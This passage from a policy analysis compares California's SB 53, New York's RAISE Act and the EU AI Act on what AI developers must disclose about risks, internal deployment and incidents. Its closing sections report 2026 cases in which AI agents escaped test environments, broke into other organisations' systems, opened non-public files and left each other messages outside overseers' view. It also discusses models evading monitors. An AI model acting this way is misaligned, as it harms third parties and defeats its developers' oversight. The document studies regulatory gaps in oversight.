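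An expert panel created by the Act reported in February 2024, after more than 250 interviews and a review of over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. It found a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of the company on safety culture, and some employees doubted they could report problems without retaliation. Boeing had reorganised its delegated unit so that managers had fewer chances to pressure its members, but the panel thought retaliation was still possible. The panel did not measure whether Boeing now told the FAA more about its designs.

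In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for several safety violations, including interference with the independence of safety officials. The agency alleged that an employee had pressed a member of the delegated unit to approve a MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule, although the member had judged that it did not meet the standards. The case suggests that the pressure continued after the reform, but also that the FAA could now detect it and had a rule to enforce. Later that month the agency let Boeing resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for individual MAX aircraft, a task it had taken back in 2019. Boeing and the FAA would do the work in alternate weeks.

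## California's and New York's reporting laws for AI developers

After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress specified which kinds of system an aircraft manufacturer must describe to the FAA. California's SB 53, the first US law of its kind for AI developers, leaves much more for the company to decide. A developer writes its own safety rules, decides how to assess its models, and is the first to judge whether an incident is serious enough to report. The state can penalise a large developer for breaking its own safety rules, but the law gives the state no routine way to check whether the developer follows them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar structure but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

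### Who SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect at the start of 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained or begun to train an AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year are large frontier developers and have extra duties.

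Most of these duties concern catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

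Whether the law applies to a company depends partly on private data, since only the developer knows exactly how much computing it used. The legislature seems to have recognized this problem, because it instructed the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered.

### Rules that developers write for themselves

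A large frontier developer must publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, which explains how the developer manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model's capabilities dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, and the risks of internal deployment (using a model inside the company, before or without public release).

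The Act sets no minimum standard for any of the ten. The developer chooses which test results would count as alarming and what it will do about them. It can also change the framework at any time, as long as it publishes any material change and its reasons within 30 days. A developer that expects to miss a commitment could weaken it first, although outsiders would see the change.

Companies have a reason to keep their promises vague, because they can be penalised only for breaking specific ones. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, saw a benefit in making such promises enforceable. In a letter reproduced in the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis prepared for lawmakers, it argued that without the law, developers could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Both effects could occur together, so that every company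 keeps a framework but few include much that a court could enforce.

A frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Every report must give basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They decide how much detail to give and, under criteria in their own frameworks, when a modification is substantial enough to need a new report.

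Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The Act gives officials no procedure for requesting that text, although the attorney general could presumably seek it in a lawsuit, as Robert Bilott did with DuPont's papers.

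### How internal-use assessments became confidential

A developer must issue the transparency report only when it makes a model available to others. For models used internally, a large developer instead sends the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to disclose their internal-use assessments publicly. The legislative analysis of the 5 September 2025 version lists 13 recent amendments, one of which replaced this requirement with confidential summaries to the Office. Others dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, limited several types of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

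The analysis gives no reason for the change on internal use. In the final Act, the legislature justified the secrecy by saying that publishing such information could threaten public safety or compromise incident response. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected even to the confidential version, calling quarterly reports unnecessary and warning that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain them from the Office.

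Confidentiality makes it less risky for a developer to be candid, but the Office receives only a summary, and the researchers and journalists who might notice an omission receive nothing. The Office must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The Act lets it forward incident reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but that clause does not mention internal-use summaries. The Office's annual reports to the legislature, which begin in 2027, need only cover incidents.

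The word "any" also matters, because a developer that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise. A developer would struggle to defend making no assessments at all, since its framework must explain how it assesses the risks of internal use. But it decides how often and how thoroughly to assess them. OpenAI states in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it adopted to comply with SB 53 and the EU's rules, that its assessment process covers models deployed externally. The process also covers internal deployment "in some cases", for the risk that a model will circumvent oversight. A company could therefore follow its framework and still leave some internal uses unassessed.

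### What the summary could contain

SB 53 does not specify what belongs in a summary. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose four categories of information. They focus on models that do sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the systems that other models run on. They include models that the public can also use, because these may have far more access and freedom inside the company.

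The table compares their proposals with the nearest things that SB 53 requires outside the summary.

| Category | Examples of what developers would disclose | Nearest requirement elsewhere in SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How far internal models surpass public ones in fields such as cyberattack; the share of computing that goes to internal models | The framework explains how the developer sets capability thresholds |
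| Usage | Which tasks the models do; how long they work without human direction; what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews | None, except that an incident report must note any link to internal use |
| Safety mitigations | How the developer monitors the models; whether staff have tried to make a model fool the monitors | The framework explains how the developer applies safeguards and reviews them before extensive internal use |
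| Governance | Who has access; which uses the developer prohibits; how it plans to respond to worrying behaviour | The framework explains internal governance |

Usage is the largest gap. Suppose a developer lets a model rewrite its training code for days at a time without human review. The developer could truthfully report in its summary that staff assessed the risk under the framework and found it acceptable, without mentioning this practice, which is what the Office would most need to know to form its own view. Even in the other three categories, a framework describes general procedures, so the Office could learn from it how a developer intends to test its monitors, but not that the current model evaded them last month.

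Charnock and colleagues recognise that some disclosures would be burdensome, so they prioritise four: which worrying behaviours the developer monitors and how it would respond, how the capabilities of internal models differ from those of public ones, what safeguards are in place, and how much of the training process humans review. They propose that developers report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. A fixed schedule is easier to enforce, but a model can gain new capabilities or access the day after a report.

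They admit that outsiders would struggle to verify a report without access to the models, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators can later use a developer's published framework as evidence against it. This is probably too optimistic. German banks' default estimates were also on record, and later defaults could expose any errors, but the estimates were still too low where they affected capital requirements. Misleading claims in a confidential summary are harder to detect, since few people can compare the summary with later events.

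Another worry is that nobody will use the summaries. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that quarterly filings could become a formality that buries real warnings, particularly when nothing has changed. Whether the summaries are used will depend partly on the Office's capacity. The Assembly Appropriations Committee thought the Office's ongoing costs under the bill might reach the low millions of dollars a year, depending largely on staffing.

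### Which incidents developers must report

Every frontier developer, large or small, has to report critical safety incidents to the Office. The term covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
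- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The harm requirement excludes some alarming events, such as a foreign intelligence service copying a developer's most capable model without anyone being hurt. Deception by a model is reportable without any harm, but the developer has to decide whether the model deceived it, whether a test provoked the behaviour, and whether the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. Reasonable engineers could disagree on all three questions, and the company has a stake in the answers.

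SB 53 has no equivalent of DuPont's duty to report a single worrying finding. An alarming test result might appear in the next quarterly summary or in the transparency report for a new model, if the developer considers it important enough to include.

The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Act requires the report to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use. The developer can file an amended report later, though trade groups complained that a company may not know all the facts after 15 days. Members of the public can also report incidents. The Office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's.

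### False statements, whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. These prohibitions are the closest the Act comes to banning selective disclosure, but they exempt statements that were made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, and they create no general duty to volunteer bad news.

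Employees can fill some of the gaps. The Act protects those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not prevent or punish their reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues if they have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger or that the developer has violated the Act. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

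Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and share its reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those a report accuses. The special protection does not cover contractors, whom the legislature removed in September 2025, or engineers who discover a danger outside their own duties. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law when they report violations.

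Developers' reports about incidents and internal use are exempt from public records requests, as are employees' reports. So a journalist who suspected that a company had failed to report an incident could not find out by requesting the Office's records.

Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are limited to $1 million per violation, or less than 18 hours of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. Unlike the law EPA used against DuPont, the Act has no daily penalty that grows while a company stays silent. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so smaller frontier developers must report incidents but face no civil penalty under the Act if they don't.

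Supporters and critics disagree about how much checking SB 53 allows. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI is right about the text of the Act, which requires no audit or inspection and gives the Office no express power to see the assessments behind a summary.

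### The missing risk tiers

In an early test of these self-written rules, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of violating SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. They disagreed over whether OpenAI's policies required extra safeguards for the model. OpenAI replied that its policies required them only for models that combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked, but it conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026).

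In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year. The new complaint concerned the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI had published in May (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The framework describes risk tiers from one to three and covers cyberattack, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any.

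OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied. It had published assessments of GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It had given Astra that framework's highest rating for cyber risk. But the Midas Project said the older framework has no assessment for loss of control.

OpenAI has a reasonable defence on the tiers themselves, based on the wording of its framework. The framework commits OpenAI to estimating risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, and sets out no tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI also promises to publish "details" of its assessments at launch, but does not explicitly promise to publish a tier for each category.

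The apparent omission of loss of control is harder to explain. In the same document, OpenAI says it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from this risk and reviews each category's tiers when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. SB 53 requires a public summary of such assessments and their results. OpenAI should therefore have published a summary if it made the assessment, and may have departed from its framework if it did not. The documents published with the models may instead have covered the assessment under other headings, although Nolan and Forlini found no section that corresponded to any of the four categories.

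The allegation had apparently led to no public ruling or penalty by November 2026. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face, but CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports the grounds as public nuisance and unfair competition. The Midas Project could make its case only because frameworks and transparency reports are public. It could not have found a similar omission in a confidential summary of internal use.

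### Where New York's law differs

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) closely resembles California's SB 53 on internal deployment. According to Charnock and colleagues, it uses almost the same words to require that developers' frameworks address the risks of internal use, and it also requires developers to send the state confidential summaries every quarter.

New York's deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter than California's. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, her office said that developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it had occurred, compared with 15 days in California. The shorter deadline will help when a company quickly recognises an incident as reportable, but less so when it spends weeks deciding whether the event qualifies, because the 72 hours start only after that decision.

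Penalties under New York's law can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have allowed ten times as much, so both states cut their maximum penalties by the same proportion before enacting their laws. New York also gives oversight to a new office within its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office's staff may be more used to examining companies' accounts of their own risk than an emergency agency's staff would be, though the office has no record with AI developers yet. Illinois has passed a similar law that, unlike the other two, requires outside audits (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026).

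### Proposals to widen SB 53

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but asked California to strengthen it in August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attack had not triggered the law's reporting rules. OpenAI proposed requiring developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

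A duty to monitor would leave less room for strategic ignorance. The proposed definition would also remove the need to wait for an injury. But the definition is narrow, and would not cover a model that sabotaged its own developer's safety research without touching anyone else's systems.

OpenAI had its own reasons to ask California for more regulation. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an expert who thought the proposal might partly reflect a wish to prevent a catastrophe but could also burden competitors less able to afford the new safeguards. These motives are a reason to look closely at what the proposal leaves out, though they do not show that it is bad.

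In September, Newsom went further with an executive order asking state agencies and outside experts for recommendations by 16 November, which could form the basis of a special legislative session, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He wanted the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss-of-control events such as the Hugging Face attack. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that he also asked how independent organisations could verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers file. For internal use, such verification could give someone outside the company a reason to examine the information behind the summary.

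The recommendations that Newsom released on 18 November would replace much of the discretion in SB 53. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards, and developers would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. Developers would also have to report more kinds of incident, and the state could order an emergency shutdown of a model. When Newsom announced these proposals, the amended law that OpenAI had asked for in August was still not in place.

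## The European Union's reporting rules for AI developers

The European Union's AI Act gives EU regulators powers that SB 53 does not give California. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, can demand the evidence behind a developer's report and test the model, and the Commission can fine a developer for a misleading answer. These powers have applied only since 2 August 2026. Lawyers disagree about whether they cover models that a developer is still testing, which matters because the incidents that prompted the AI Office's questions happened during tests.

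### What the Act requires

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of task. Under the EU's AI Act, every company that provides one must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content (Uuk, 2026, *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*). The rules are lighter for open-source models unless they have systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities.

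The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of these models have extra duties:

- They must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will.
- They must evaluate the model, partly through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.
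- They must assess and reduce its systemic risks and protect it against theft and cyberattack.
- They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.

The Act leaves most of the detail to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, and a provider can show that it complies with the Act in other ways. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

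### Evidence and judgement in the Model Report

The Code's safety and security chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits signatories to giving the AI Office a Model Report on each model with systemic risk. They may redact the report only where national security laws require it. In California, by contrast, the state has no routine way to see what a developer has redacted.

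The report mixes raw evidence with the provider's own account of it.

| What the provider supplies | Kind of information |
|---|---|
| Why it considers the risks acceptable, and what would undermine that conclusion | Provider's judgement |
| Estimates of each risk, with and without safeguards | Provider's judgement |
| How it built the model and how people use it, including to develop or oversee other models | Provider's summary |
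| Safety and security measures, and the limits of the safety measures | Provider's summary |
| All evaluation results relevant to the risks, with methods and scoring | Measurements, but the provider decides which are relevant |
| At least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation | Raw evidence |
| Records of particular test runs that materially inform the understanding of a risk | Raw evidence, chosen by the provider |
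| The system prompt, meaning the standing instructions the model receives | Original text |
| Available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers | Outsiders' findings, within the limits of confidentiality agreements |
| Plans for developing the model over the next six months | Provider's forecast |

The random samples let the AI Office see what an evaluation looked like, but five are too few to reliably reveal uncommon behaviour. If a model tries to disable its monitoring in 1% of test runs, the chance that five random runs include at least one attempt is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. If it tries in 10% of runs, the chance is still only 41%. To have a 95% chance of seeing behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs, the AI Office would need 299 samples. It can ask for more, but it needs some reason to suspect they would be worth reading.

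An honest provider that noticed the attempts would have to include them anyway, because they would materially inform the understanding of a risk. The samples are more useful against a provider that summarises its records favourably, because the summary has to be consistent with at least some of those records. But the provider also draws the samples, so the AI Office has to trust that they are random.

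The word "relevant" also means that a company that ran ten evaluations could leave some out of the report because it considered them irrelevant. However, signatories must keep a detailed description of the evaluations they conducted under the Code, including results, for at least ten years after release, and provide it on request. This record comes close to the list of tests that, in theory, would stop a firm from hiding a result by claiming it never ran the test. It does not clearly cover informal experiments that the provider ran for other purposes.

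The description of how people use the model partly fills the gap SB 53 leaves on internal use. But the AI Office receives a Model Report only for models the provider places on the market.

### When the report is due

A signatory must give the AI Office the Model Report by the time it releases the model in the EU. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the release, so it may start reading on the day customers start using the model.

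The AI Office may also have to wait about three weeks after a model's release for the test results behind a provider's conclusion that the risks are acceptable. If the office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must explain why the provider considers the risks acceptable and describe any material changes in the wider risk landscape, but it need not contain the evaluation results, the samples or the outside evaluators' reports.

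Providers must update the report if something materially undermines their case that the risks are acceptable, such as a serious incident, a near miss or a large change in what the model can do. They must also update it every six months for their most capable models on the market, unless the model is unchanged, will be replaced by a more capable one within a month, or qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier model. Providers must send each update to the AI Office within five business days of approving it internally, so a slow approval process delays disclosure.

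### When outsiders must test the model

The Code requires both the provider's own staff and qualified outside evaluators to test a model. The outside evaluators must be financially independent of the provider and have adequate time and access, including, where appropriate, access to versions of the model with the fewest safeguards. The provider chooses these evaluators but must explain its choice to the AI Office.

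There are two exceptions. One covers models that are similarly safe or safer than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on quick tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. The provider must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no other difference that could materially raise the risk. A new flagship model will usually score higher than its predecessors, so this exception should mostly help smaller models. But the provider makes the comparison itself, and the reference model can be one it released before the Code existed, for which it never had to write a Model Report.

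The other exception applies when a provider has searched early and still cannot find a qualified evaluator. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. The provider must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. A provider that uses either exception must justify it in the Model Report, so the AI Office will at least know that nobody outside the company has tested the model.

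### Reporting serious incidents

According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Code sets deadlines for reporting these incidents and also covers cybersecurity breaches.

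| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

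The reporting period starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start it. SB 53 allows 15 days for most incidents.

The initial report gives the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the provider's response. It must also describe the available material on the model's involvement, but the provider does not have to hand it over. An analysis of the cause, including the model's outputs, can follow later. The provider updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Most of this is the provider's own account, but the description of the available material would help the AI Office decide what to demand.

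The Code also makes clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should make companies less afraid to report than they were under the EPA's 1991 amnesty for late chemical studies, which treated every submission as a violation.

Incident reports can also expose mistakes in a Model Report. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) describes evaluations as producing claims about risk, and incident reports as showing where those claims fell short. For example, a provider that had judged a model unlikely to attack outside systems would have to explain such an attack within days.

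However, the Code cannot widen the Act's definition of a serious incident, and under its own terms the Act's definitions prevail in any conflict. A model that broke into a company's network and copied some files might meet the Code's description of a serious cybersecurity breach without clearly causing any of the four harms in the Act. The provider could then argue that the law did not require it to report the breach.

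### Demanding evidence and testing the model

Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can require a provider to supply documents and any further information needed to show that it complies with its duties. According to a law-firm summary on Mondaq, a legal news service, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

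Because the rule covers "incomplete" information, a partial answer like the one DuPont gave EPA in 1997 could lead to a fine even if it contained no false figures. But the AI Office first has to ask the right question, since a provider can answer a narrow request completely and still leave out what matters most.

If a developer's answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Commission's panel of independent scientists. It can request access to the model through a software interface or other technical means, including the source code, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. After that, the Commission can require corrective measures or restrict the model's availability in the EU.

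Without this power, the AI Office had depended on developers' goodwill. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new cybersecurity model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no agreement on access to its Mythos model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

The maximum fine for ignoring a request, answering it misleadingly or obstructing an evaluation is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For companies with turnover above €500 million, the maximum is therefore 3%, or about 11 days of turnover, which is far more than the maximum penalty under SB 53.

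The AI Office can inspect premises and interview people, and inspectors who question engineers may learn things that no document contains. According to Mondaq, however, these powers apply to investigations of certain AI systems, meaning the products built on models, and not to investigations of the models themselves. A company that makes both may have trouble separating the two.

The AI Office also needs people who can interpret what it receives. It added 38 staff in summer 2026 and opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. A year earlier, the experts who led drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 staff in the office's AI safety unit alone, assuming the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

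### The first requests

The AI Office first used Article 91 on 29 August 2026, when it sent two sets of requests. According to Mondaq, one set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. It also asked how those companies complied with copyright law.

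Press accounts often do not distinguish clearly between the two sets of requests. Arab48 reports that more than 30 companies replied about safety and security. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), which carries a German news agency's report, gives the same number for requests about copyright and safety together. Mondaq distinguishes the two sets most clearly but gives no number for the safety set, so it is uncertain how many companies had to answer questions about safety.

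The Commission did not publish a list of recipients. In October its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, named OpenAI and Anthropic and mentioned several Chinese companies. She described questions about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). These topics match the August safety requests so closely that she was probably describing the same letters. But Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* presents the letters she described as following advice from the scientific panel, which met on 9 October. By either account, the AI Office was no longer relying on what the companies had volunteered. It had found that information insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*.

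The Commission was reviewing the replies by 11 October but does not appear to have published any. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the questions covered how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor. It probably still lacked a complete list of incidents nearly three months after the first requests, since it had to ask how many there had been.

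By late November the Commission had apparently announced no violation, fine or evaluation under Article 92. In an open letter, which Uuk also summarises, three civil society groups urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The groups argued that the most demanding duties still depended on what providers declared about themselves, and that the EU needed to be able to verify claims about computing use and test results.

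### Does the Act cover models in testing?

A legal analysis in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) points to two definitions in the EU's AI Act that together suggest a company owes no incident report for a model it has never released, however dangerous the model is. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release on the market. The Act defines a provider as a company that places a model on the market, which means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU.

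A Commission official took a middle position, according to Punto Informatico. He said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing but would apply them if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as he believed had happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The Act gives this view some support, because its exemption for research and testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and an agent inside another company's network is plainly no longer in a laboratory. But a model's escape is not obviously a way of supplying it for distribution or use.

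Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that even models a company never releases may fall under the EU AI Act. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required OpenAI to report. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

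Their conclusion is plausible because small differences between similar incidents could decide whether the duty to report applies. Suppose a company tests two models, one already on sale in the EU and one unreleased, and each escapes and disables a hospital's computers. The case for a duty to report is much stronger for the model on sale. For the unreleased one, it could depend on whether courts uphold the Commission's interpretation and whether the hospital is in the EU.

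Signatories of the Code, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have promised more than the narrow reading of the Act requires. They agreed to track and report serious incidents across a model's "entire lifecycle", which under the Code includes development before release. But a voluntary code cannot extend the law, and a signatory facing a fine would have good reason to make that argument.

The narrow reading could also limit the Commission's power under Article 91, which lets it demand only information relevant to a provider's duties under the Act. The Commission could still ask OpenAI and Anthropic some questions about failed tests, because both have models on the market, and a weakness in how a company contains an unreleased model may be relevant to how it secures its released ones.

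Even on the Commission's reading, the AI Office has no clear right to hear about an unreleased model that tries to escape and fails. The attempt might appear in the Model Report if the company later releases the model. But the company may never have to write a Model Report if it decides the model is too dangerous to release.

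## What governments were told about the 2026 AI agent incidents

In July 2026, a model that OpenAI had never intended to release got out of its test environment and attacked another company. OpenAI was running the model as agents, which use software tools to work through a task on their own. This was one of several cases that year in which a developer's agents reached other people's systems without permission. Where the dates are public, most of the delay in telling governments came before the developer knew what its agents had done. But OpenAI also waited about four weeks after finding out before it told Australia.

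| | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare portal | German developer wiki | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | OpenAI's agents broke into the company's systems, 11–13 July | An OpenAI agent opened files that were not public, 18 June | Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used the site as a message board, 11 May–2 July | Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations, from April |
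| When the developer knew | 20 July, after missing earlier warnings | By 12 August | Not public | Not public, but before 30 July |
| Who found it | Hugging Face found the intrusion, and OpenAI connected it to its agents | OpenAI, in a review of old records | Four outside researchers documented it | Anthropic, in a review of past test runs |
| Whom the developer told, and when | European Commission, before the public announcement of 21 July | Australian government, 10 September | European Commission, date not public | European Commission, before the public announcement of 30 July |
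| Did a law require it? | EU: disputed. California: reportedly not | Probably no AI-specific law | EU: unclear | EU: disputed |

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not know whose agent it was but had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Law enforcement therefore heard of the attack at least four days before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible.

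OpenAI gave its chronology in a technical report in August. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. Two days later, a security alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had saved, and on 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the attack. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the probable connection that day and told the public on 21 July.

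During the week after the attack, then, OpenAI had no finding to withhold. But it had missed several chances to discover the problem earlier.

| Date | What OpenAI staff noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they should not have | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
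| 27 June | Responders traced suspicious network activity to a cybersecurity test whose agents were exchanging messages | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | An internal service failed, and responders found signs that someone had taken control of it | OpenAI took the service offline and tightened its defences, then resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity in the research systems | OpenAI began stopping the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

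OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in early July it did not yet understand the broader significance of the messages and internet access. It also acknowledged in the technical report that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. In May, agents had used other people's Hugging Face credentials, which they found exposed online, though OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack.

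OpenAI's ignorance counts as part of the supervisory information gap, because the company could have reduced it with little effort by passing an observation from one team to another. The people who saw the warnings probably did not understand how serious they were. The ignorance does not look strategic, because SB 53 did not require developers to report agents merely for reaching the internet, so staff had little reason to fear that investigating would turn up something they had to report.

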